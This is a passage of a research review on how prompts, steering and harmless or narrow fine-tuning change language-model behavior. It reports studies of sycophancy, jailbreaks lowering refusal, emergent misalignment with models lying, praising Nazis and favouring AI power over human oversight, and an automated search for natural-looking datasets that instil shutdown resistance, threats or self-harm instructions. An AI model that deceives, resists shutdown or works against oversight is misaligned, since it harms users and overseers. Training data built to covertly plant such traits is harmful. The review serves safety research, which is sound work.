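| Concise, expert | 81% → 48% | 28% → 71% |
| Efficient, helpful | 53% → 39% | 29% → 95% |
| Curious, empathetic | 82% → 93% | 44% → 88% |
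| Engaging, impartial | 98% → 99% | 30% → 48% |
| Polite, efficient | 70% → 98% | 44% → 64% |

Asking for both styles restored much of the style that the first instruction had weakened, but in the first two rows it canceled the first instruction's effect. The first instructions in those two rows also shorten answers. In the other three rows, the style requested first stayed as strong or became stronger, so many side effects are not fixed trade-offs. Steering toward the weakened style gave broadly similar results, but it reduced conciseness further, to 37 percent.

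The effects also varied by model and subject. They were generally larger in casual conversation than in practical tasks. They were strong in Qwen3-8B, but GPT-5-mini showed only weak effects in practical tasks, so results from the two small models may exaggerate the effects in stronger ones.

Elaboration may be easier to request than to suppress. In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) trained versions of a small Qwen2.5 model on the same questions with different styles of answer. One version learned to answer proportionately, and another learned to avoid saying too little. Han then told both to cover the request and go no further. Over 50 Chinese test prompts, the proportionate version averaged 22 characters and the second version averaged 40. When both were told not to add extra help, the difference was smaller and statistically uncertain. A third version,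 trained to give minimal answers, averaged 27 characters, when it should have written less than the proportionate one. Such small differences therefore need confirmation on a larger test.

Rewording a prompt can change accuracy as well as style. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), adding a persona or reordering paragraphs reduced the number of correct answers more than replacing the people or things in a problem did, even though adding a persona or reordering left all the problem's numbers and relations the same. The comparison is only descriptive because some kinds of change had more variants, and so more chances to cause an error. Still, a list of behaviors limited to refusal, sycophancy, elaboration and hedging would leave out this effect on accuracy.

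### How prompts differ from steering vectors

Prompts and steering vectors can have similar side effects without making the same changes inside a model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) isolated a prompt's effect by taking an answer that a model had written under a steering prompt and running it through the model twice, with and without that prompt. The difference between the two residual streams at each token is the prompt's effect on that token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sycophancy prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary activation steering adds the same vector at every token.

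Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a form of steering that sets its strength separately for each token:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v

The function λ estimates from the residual stream how strongly a prompt would act at that token. This method did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, so some side effects of ordinary steering may come from changing tokens that a prompt would not affect. That would be consistent with Yang and colleagues' comparison, in which written prompts had an advantage.

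A single vector may not capture what a prompt does, even if its strength varies from token to token. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) recorded the residual stream for the same texts or images under different questions, such as what topic a story is about and what emotion it expresses. They tested how complex a transformation must be to turn the recordings for one question into those for another. The simplest transformation adds the same vector to every recording, as steering does. More complex ones also rotate and stretch the recordings or mix their dimensions freely.

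Adding a vector, rotating and rescaling explained much of the change in the six models tested and brought the output closer to what the new question would produce. But only a transformation that mixed the dimensions came close to grouping the inputs as the new question required, for example by emotion, and it improved the output further. These prompts changed the task rather than the assistant's manner, so a request to be friendlier might need a simpler transformation. Researchers would need to test the same behaviors with steering and prompting on the same model to know whether a ranking of side effects from steering experiments also holds for prompts.

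### Sycophancy before and after post-training

A user may change a model's answer by suggesting one along with the question, as in "I think the answer is B", or by objecting after the model has answered correctly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 13 versions of open models from different stages of training, from base models to released assistants, using multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

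The researchers separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how strongly a suggestion moves it:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

A model can switch to a suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested one 0.10, a gap of 2.1 in natural log-probability. If the suggestion changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.30, the gap falls to 0.6, a push of about 1.5, and the model keeps its answer. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, the gap would have been 0.25, and the same push would have made it switch.

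Post-training increased the top answer's typical lead over the second-best answer by a factor of about 2 to 20. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models when a suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion pushed them no less. Conversely, any change that makes a model less sure of its answers could raise its sycophancy score without making it more deferential.

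Base models already followed suggestions, and they ranked different sources much as the released models did. In ten comparisons between sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is almost always wrong, base and released models agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases across model families and datasets. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much effect as a professor's claim that the answer was B, so much of what looks like deference may come from mentioning the letter.

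When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test usually kept their correct answers. Two gave up at most 20 percent, however firmly they held them, and the third, Qwen2.5, exceeded 20 percent only among its least firmly held answers. Released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held answers and 6 to 52 percent of their most firmly held ones.

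Objections that named another answer changed models' answers even more often. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52 percent of questions when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came after their answer. The base version of Llama-3.1 also gave way about half the time in this test, so post-trained models differ most clearly from base models when the objection offers no alternative. In the Tülu-3 models, giving way was most common after fine-tuning on example answers and fell after training on preferences, while in OLMo-2 it increased at every stage.

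Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a partly conflicting conclusion from 741 versions of models in 30 lineages, each running from early training to a released model. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They then inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and added an opinion or objection from the user. To isolate the effect of pressure, they took how often the model changed the verdict and subtracted how often it did so after a neutral remark.

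In most lineages, models already followed the user's opinion and abandoned the earlier verdict before post-training. From the base model to the released one, the effect of an opposing opinion typically changed by 11 percentage points, in either direction. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps when instruction data was added in a late stage of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning on example answers, then rose from 10 to 27 points.

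Part of the conflict comes from differences between the tests. A model may abandon a moral verdict that someone else wrote more readily than a factual answer of its own. Huang and Cai's main measure also uses an opinion that names the opposite verdict, and named alternatives moved some of Yao and colleagues' base models too. The OLMo-3 result raises another problem, because a "base" model already trained on instructions is a poor stand-in for one with no assistant training.

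Post-training has a clearer effect on which questions make a model give in to pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for released models by using earlier versions, after accounting for what the models' answers without pressure could already predict. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version from its own preference training removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19 percent. Two assistants with the same average sycophancy can therefore give in on different questions, even if they share a base model.

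### What jailbreaks change inside a model

Jailbreaks are meant to lower refusal, and besides refusal itself, researchers have mainly studied whether the model still represents a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting markers. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so harmful requests that it would answer lay near harmless ones.

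Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

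The test is less decisive than it looks because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so the refusal direction could make that word more likely regardless of how the model represents harm. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers acknowledged that the direction may act at a shallow level, by producing refusal words.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. One lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. Another lowered the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. The third lowered both. The refusal direction therefore can't fully determine whether a model refuses.

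The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to answer, although more weakly for the jailbreak that had lowered both signals. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing harm too late to change its answer. But they computed this later direction by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so it may partly reflect the text the model has just written.

They also fine-tuned models so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The training also included explicit refusals of harmful requests, which probably account for some of the improvement.

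## Fine-tuning on harmless data

Most developers who fine-tune a chat model want it to answer medical questions, solve math problems or use a friendlier tone, and their examples contain nothing harmful. The fine-tuned models often refuse less anyway, although some refuse more. Sycophancy can also increase, depending on who wrote the examples and how the model learns from them. Other harmless-looking data has different effects, such as making the model respond as if it were in another century.

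### Refusal

An early demonstration comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an answer with the worst of five harm ratings from a GPT-4 judge:

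| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates were so low that they could hardly fall, but increases of 12 to 26 points are still large. Faster training on smaller batches generally did more damage, while extra passes through the data did not always add to it. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more affected than other kinds, so a single average hides the differences between them.

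More recently, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions. These models were matched controls for models trained on subtly bad advice, but they changed too. The Llama control refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model. The Qwen control refused 31 points fewer when it answered directly, but only 9 points fewer when it reasoned first, a drop within the noise.

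The test used 35 harmful requests, and Kaplan had not planned this comparison in advance. With so few requests, the test can reliably detect only changes of at least about 20 points for Llama and 23 for Qwen without reasoning. The Llama result is therefore borderline, and the Qwen result is clearer.

A second judge rated the same models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). The Llama control's average rating rose by 0.46, while the Qwen control's fell by 0.23. The Llama control may have replaced some flat refusals with harmless answers, much as models steered toward the assistant character did when given role-play jailbreaks.

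Kaplan also measured self-interest, meaning whether a model accepts more resources, access or influence than its task needs. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the share of acceptable answers by 2.2 points in Llama and raised it by 5.0 points in Qwen without reasoning, but the Qwen gain disappeared when answers that took no position were excluded. Llama gave acceptable answers only about 63 percent of the time, so its share could have moved much further in either direction. Refusal changed much more than self-interest in the same models, as the hypothesis predicts, but this compares refusal with only one other behavior.

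Training Qwen on correct advice shifted its residual stream along a power-seeking direction. Replacing the correct answers with harmful ones added a further shift about half that size. Yet the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse on the self-interest test, so a shift along a direction named for a trait doesn't by itself show that the trait has changed.

Refusal can also move the other way. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 English examples and checked that none touched on safety. They translated the examples into eight other languages, including Chinese and Irish, and fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on each version. Including repeats and extra settings, they compared 357 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a model should refuse, in both English and the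 language of training.

The results for the three smallest models on the English requests show how much the outcome can vary:

| Share of harmful requests answered | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

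Part of this pattern could come from the models choosing more randomly, which would pull both low and high rates toward the middle. But Gemma went far past 50 percent, which randomness alone can't explain. Qwen3-0.6B also began to answer fewer harmless requests, so it may have become a worse model overall. A gentler training setting changed Gemma less but still moved all three models.

The larger models changed less, and whether a model complied with more or fewer harmful requests depended on the language of the request. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed after training in English. Training in other languages generally made it refuse more of the English requests, but after training in Portuguese it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training Llama-3.2-1B in Hindi had the opposite effect, raising its compliance with English requests by 16 points and lowering its compliance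 with Hindi requests from 23.0 to 13.7 percent.

These results support the idea that refusal is easy to disturb, but a simple loss of refusal doesn't explain them. The change in compliance is also hard to predict from how far a model has moved internally. Hawkins and colleagues computed the difference-of-means vector between harmful and harmless requests before and after training, and measured how far it had shifted. English training caused the largest shift in five of the six models but often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance.

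### Training objectives and task performance

The same examples can change a model differently depending on the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning with such a comparison. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared these three objectives with three others on math, engineering, law and cybersecurity.

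When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on grade-school math, jailbreaks succeeded about equally often under all six training objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. The rates diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, and the model became vulnerable fastest under ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. By 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had a jailbreak success rate of 8.7 percent and solved 60.0 percent of the math problems. With inoculation prompting, the jailbreak success rate was 9.3 percent and the model solved 73.5 percent of the problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behavior with the request and is less likely to show it elsewhere.

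Averaged over all amounts of training, the objectives differed much less. Within engineering, law and cybersecurity, the six average jailbreak rates were at most 1.6 points apart, with margins of error of 1.7 to 1.9 points. The range was wider in math, from 6.8 percent for ORPO to 11.5 percent for an objective that should have limited the damage because it penalizes departures from the original model. The comparison also reflects differences in data, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as rejected examples and so gave the model some safety training that ordinary fine-tuning did not.

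Besides the change in refusal under jailbreaks, models became more likely to endorse statements associated with narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy after enough training with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting. ORPO and the penalty for departing from the original model produced no statistically significant change of this kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not score many behaviors at each amount of training, so we can't tell from this experiment which behavior changes first.

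A developer normally trains until the model does its task well. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should measure safety at that point rather than after an arbitrary amount of training. They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, four of which had answers they could check. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the models 1,840 harmful questions.

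Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. After the last pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer than before, and only the 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave more harmful answers on average than before. Testing after only one pass would therefore have shown a loss of safety that might not be present in a model trained until its accuracy peaked.

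This differs from the steady rise that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, even though both groups trained on the same kind of math problems. Different tests may explain some of the gap, because one group used jailbreaks and the other used mostly plain harmful questions. A model could go back to refusing plain requests and still be easier to jailbreak.

Some apparent losses of refusal were nonsensical replies misclassified as unsafe. Two of the training sets, ARC and BoolQ, require answers of a single letter or word, and after training on them, the Qwen models often answered harmful questions the same way. The safety judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled many of these one-character replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these labels reflected a lack of ability rather than a lack of safety. Even on coherent answers from models trained on Alpaca, a judge of harmfulness and a judge of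 compliance sometimes disagreed about the effect of training.

### Sycophancy from neutral preferences

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the training examples contain no sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly at first. A user then objected in one of 11 ways, none of which named another answer. Models switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 32 percent of the time after preference training with DPO.

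The cause was the choice of models that had written the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The developers wanted OLMo to learn from the difference in quality. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is:

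reward(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

Here p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two writers would produce answer y. Training on this reward can teach the model any way the writers differ, including habits that don't show in any single pair of answers. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximated the difference by ln(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the two writers give in to objections. This value is 0 when the rates are equal. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the value was about 3.1.

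The researchers then trained 15 versions of OLMo on answers from different pairs of models. This one number explained 76 percent of the variance in sycophancy among them. The clearest evidence comes from reversing the labels. Sycophancy was 12 percent before DPO and rose to 35 percent when the large Qwen model's answers were the chosen ones, but it fell to 0.6 percent when the labels on the same answers were swapped.

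Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that compare chosen and rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO. Comparing against a less sycophantic writer therefore seems to matter more than imitating a sycophantic one.

Blank and colleagues looked for more obvious causes of the sycophancy and found none. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one exchange between the user and the model, and the user made a factual correction in just 11 examples. A judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6 percent of the time. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole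 dataset.

These results help explain why preference training lowered sycophancy in Tülu-3 but raised it in other models. Tülu's developers took the answers for preference training from many models. When Blank and colleagues used answers from the two Qwen models instead, preference training more than doubled Tülu's sycophancy.

Sycophancy can change a lot without any examples of it in the data, which fits the hypothesis. But it fell as readily as it rose, and the behavior of the models that wrote the data largely predicted the direction. The experiment also didn't score any other behavior this way. A 32-billion-parameter model differs from a 0.6-billion-parameter one in many ways, and DPO may have transferred several of those differences at least as strongly as sycophancy.

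### Sycophancy from warmth

Training a model to sound warm changes its character more deliberately, but the side effects are easier to compare. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chat models and had the models' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The dataset contained 1,617 conversations, according to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions about general facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

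Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without stating a belief.

Most of the 11-point gap reflects a general loss of accuracy. In the analysis that included false beliefs, the warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, which leaves roughly 4 points for agreement with the user. This extra agreement was partly a result of how the training defined warmth. The definition included validating language, and a model that learns to validate users' feelings may also start to validate their claims.

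The control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general caused the warm models' extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. A system prompt asking for warmth also raised error rates, but its effect was smaller and less consistent than that of fine-tuning.

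Accuracy and agreement changed in the warm models, but they refused requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, about as often as the original models did. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and math were also mostly unaffected, although the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. AdvBench requests are easy to recognize as harmful, so a subtler test might have detected a change in refusal. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusal is among the first behaviors to change under almost any perturbation.

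### Length and hedging

Few of these studies treat length as an outcome, and none scores hedging. Ibrahim and colleagues measured length to rule it out as an explanation for the errors. Warm models averaged 734 characters per answer, 16 percent fewer than the originals' 877. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth on errors only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, instructions to be outgoing or engaging usually made answers longer. A sociable style can therefore go with longer or shorter answers, depending on how the model acquires it.

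Kaplan's medical training made the Qwen model write longer reasoning before answering. The original model almost never reached its 8,000-token limit before answering. After training on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30 percent of the test questions, compared with 40 percent after training on harmful advice, so the content of the advice made little difference. The training examples contained no written reasoning, so the added length must be a side effect.

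Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the most extreme change in length, replies of a single character. Models trained to answer school science questions with a letter also gave one-letter answers when asked about unrelated, harmful subjects. Under the hypothesis, this is a collapse of elaboration, but it appeared in the safety results as a change in harmfulness. Other studies of harmless fine-tuning could contain similar effects if they count harmful answers without checking whether the answers make sense.

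The accuracy tests used here record only whether an answer is wrong, so they can't show whether fine-tuning makes a model hedge less and state more of its errors confidently. Scoring the same answers for expressed doubt would be an easy way to find out.

### Side effects outside the four behaviors

Some harmless-looking data change a model in ways unrelated to refusing, agreeing, elaborating or hedging. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier cases. In weird generalization, a model draws a much broader lesson from narrow data than anyone intended. For example, a model trained on outdated bird names acted as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mention it. For example, a model can acquire a preference for a particular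 animal by training on number sequences written by another model with that preference.

Such effects also occur in commercial models. A business-skills dataset used in training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, although the data looked ordinary and had no obvious connection to honesty.

Researchers had found only a few dozen examples of this kind, mostly by hand or by accident. Ye and colleagues, a team from the research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search. They chose eight target behaviors:

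- giving instructions for self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- speaking as if from the nineteenth century
- acting distressed
- preferring academia
- siding with the Trisolarans, the alien invaders in a science fiction novel

For each behavior, the researchers looked for small datasets of about 150 questions and answers that would produce it but didn't look as if they would. In one method, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, and another generates the examples. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and score the result. They keep the best descriptions, ask a language model to modify them slightly, and repeat the process. A second method trains a model to write effective examples, and two other methods rewrite or filter existing data.

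The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger judge confirmed that 6,575 of them (72 percent) produced the target behavior, and a judge model rated many of these as natural as real post-training data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search used a small model, but 72 percent of the datasets also produced their target behavior in all five other models tested. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, 53 percent did.

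To test whether people could predict the effects, Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviors each dataset would produce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63 percent of the time, and a frontier language model was right 86 percent of the time. Chance was 50 percent, because many datasets produced several of the behaviors and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended target counted, the researchers were right 21 percent of the time and the model 57 percent, and chance was 12.5 percent.

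This collection shows that harmless-looking data can move behaviors other than the four in the hypothesis. It can't show how often ordinary data do so, because the researchers selected these datasets for their effects. The 72 percent success rate covers only candidates that had already done well in the search. The target behaviors often appeared in only a modest share of answers, and some datasets didn't have the same effect when the researchers trained on them again. To estimate what is typical, researchers would need to train models on a random sample of ordinary datasets and score each model on a long list of behaviors.

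One result from the same collection nevertheless resembles the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Only 8 of the 64 datasets in the prediction test were meant to produce resistance to shutdown, but 67 percent of the 64 did. Someone who always predicted resistance to shutdown would have been right about more datasets than the average researcher. The frontier model also usually gave this answer when it missed the intended target.

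Ye and colleagues doubt that so many datasets teach a model to value its own survival. They think fine-tuning instead makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. If they are right, datasets built for very different purposes share the side effect of reducing refusals and disclaimers. They have not tested this explanation directly. One test would be to fine-tune the same model on ordinary datasets of the same size, then count disclaimers and refusals separately from statements that oppose being shut down.

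## Which behaviors change in emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on examples that are bad in one narrow way also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. This is a harder test of the hypothesis than harmless fine-tuning, because the side effects are large and cover many behaviors. If refusal and sycophancy were the easiest behaviors to disturb, they should change the most. In the most detailed measurement so far, deception changes most consistently, while sycophancy and compliance with dangerous requests change less than most other behaviors.

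### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. According to a follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. It also suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

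*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The second result suggests that the context of the insecure code matters as well as the code itself. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples does become misaligned when the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

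Most later studies copied the original way of measuring the effect. The model answers a few open-ended questions, often the same eight, such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The resulting rate measures how often a model gives misaligned answers, but doesn't distinguish between threats, lies and flattery.

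### Eight behaviors in 104 fine-tuned models

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure the behaviors separately. They fine-tuned eight open chat models on each of 13 datasets, for a total of 104 fine-tuned models. Most datasets contain insecure code or wrong answers about subjects such as medicine, law, finance, cars or math. Others teach a bad trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination.

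The benchmark has 3,202 test prompts, about 400 for each of eight behaviors. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers remove every prompt on a subject that appears in its training data. A model trained on insecure code, for example, is not tested on requests for malware. They also leave out a behavior if the training data teaches it directly or if fewer than 100 of its prompts remain. The original and fine-tuned models then each answer the same remaining prompts ten times, and two judge models rate the answers, with incoherent ones excluded.

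The researchers divide each change by the headroom, which is the gap between the starting rate and 100 percent, to get Δ. For example, Mistral's Ministral-3-14B gave abusive answers to 1.8 percent of the relevant prompts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised that rate by an average of 63.3 percentage points, so Δ is 0.633 / 0.982, or about 0.64. The model's deception rate rose by only 27.3 points, but it started at 57.8 percent, so Δ is 0.273 / 0.422, or about 0.65. The two Δ scores are almost equal, although abuse rose by more than twice as many points.

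The table shows both measures, averaged over the models. The last column gives the result for matched controls, which learned from good answers:

| Behavior | Rate before fine-tuning | Average rise, in points | Δ after bad answers | Δ after good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 40–70% | 21 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 18–46% | 19 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 2–17% | 21 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
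| Anti-human sentiment | 0–1% | 23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0–5% | 21 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0–10% | 16 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 6–48% | 11 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 2–9% | 5 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The controls changed very little on average, so the bad answers caused most of the effect. Twelve of the 13 datasets have a control with the same prompts. The control for insecure code is secure code, mostly with different prompts. The one clear exception was Ministral trained on secure code, which had an average Δ of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.09. Some of Ministral's apparent misalignment after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

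The controls are also evidence against the idea that almost any fine-tuning disturbs refusal and sycophancy. Averaged over the controls, sycophancy did not change and dangerous answers became slightly rarer. But an average change near zero could hide increases in some models and decreases in others, as in the multilingual experiments by Hawkins and colleagues. The training was also fairly light, with one pass through each dataset.

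### Deception

Deception rose in all seven models that changed noticeably. On the headroom-adjusted scale, it rose more than any other behavior in six of them, and it had the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets.

This result depends a good deal on the adjustment, because deception started from such high rates. Measured in points, deception rose more than the other behaviors only in the three Gemma models. Abuse rose most in Ministral, and anti-human sentiment rose most in Llama-3.3-70B and the two Qwen3 models. Anti-human sentiment here means agreeing, for example, that an AI should have more power or less human oversight, which the models almost never did before fine-tuning.

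Gemma-4-31B provides the best evidence that deception may take less training to increase than the other seven behaviors. Its deception rate rose from 70 to about 83 percent, while no other behavior rose by more than 7 points. But Domingues and colleagues gave each model only one fixed amount of training, so they couldn't observe the order in which the behaviors changed.

The deception test uses prompts that pressure a model to deny a fact it knows or has just learned from the prompt. A model can fail because it has become more dishonest or more willing to play along with the scenario. In the second case, the behavior would be closer to sycophancy than one would expect from a test of deception.

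The judges are also less reliable on deception than on most of the other behaviors. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two judges' kappas were 0.44 and 0.36 on deception, compared with averages of 0.59 and 0.60 over all eight behaviors. These figures are rough because they rest on about 22 answers per behavior.

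### Refusal and sycophancy

Sycophancy ranks seventh of the eight behaviors and dangerous content sixth, whether the changes are in points or adjusted for headroom. The results differ greatly between models:

| Model | Average Δ over the behaviors | Deception Δ | Sycophancy Δ | Change in refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −4.1 |
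| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Sycophancy clearly rose in Qwen3-32B but hardly changed in Gemma-3-4B, although the two models have similar averages. In the Gemma models, it was among the behaviors that changed least. These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency for sycophancy to change before other behaviors.

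The results also varied with the form of sycophancy. Each model took three tests. The average Δ was 0.248 for giving answers that matched the user's stated politics, 0.125 for accepting a wrong answer that the user proposed, and 0.005 (uncertainty range −0.126 to 0.033) for giving in when the user objected to a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?" This also suggests that agreeing with a suggestion and giving in to an objection are separate behaviors. However, the third test put the earlier question and its correct answer in the system message, so the model may not have treated the answer as its own.

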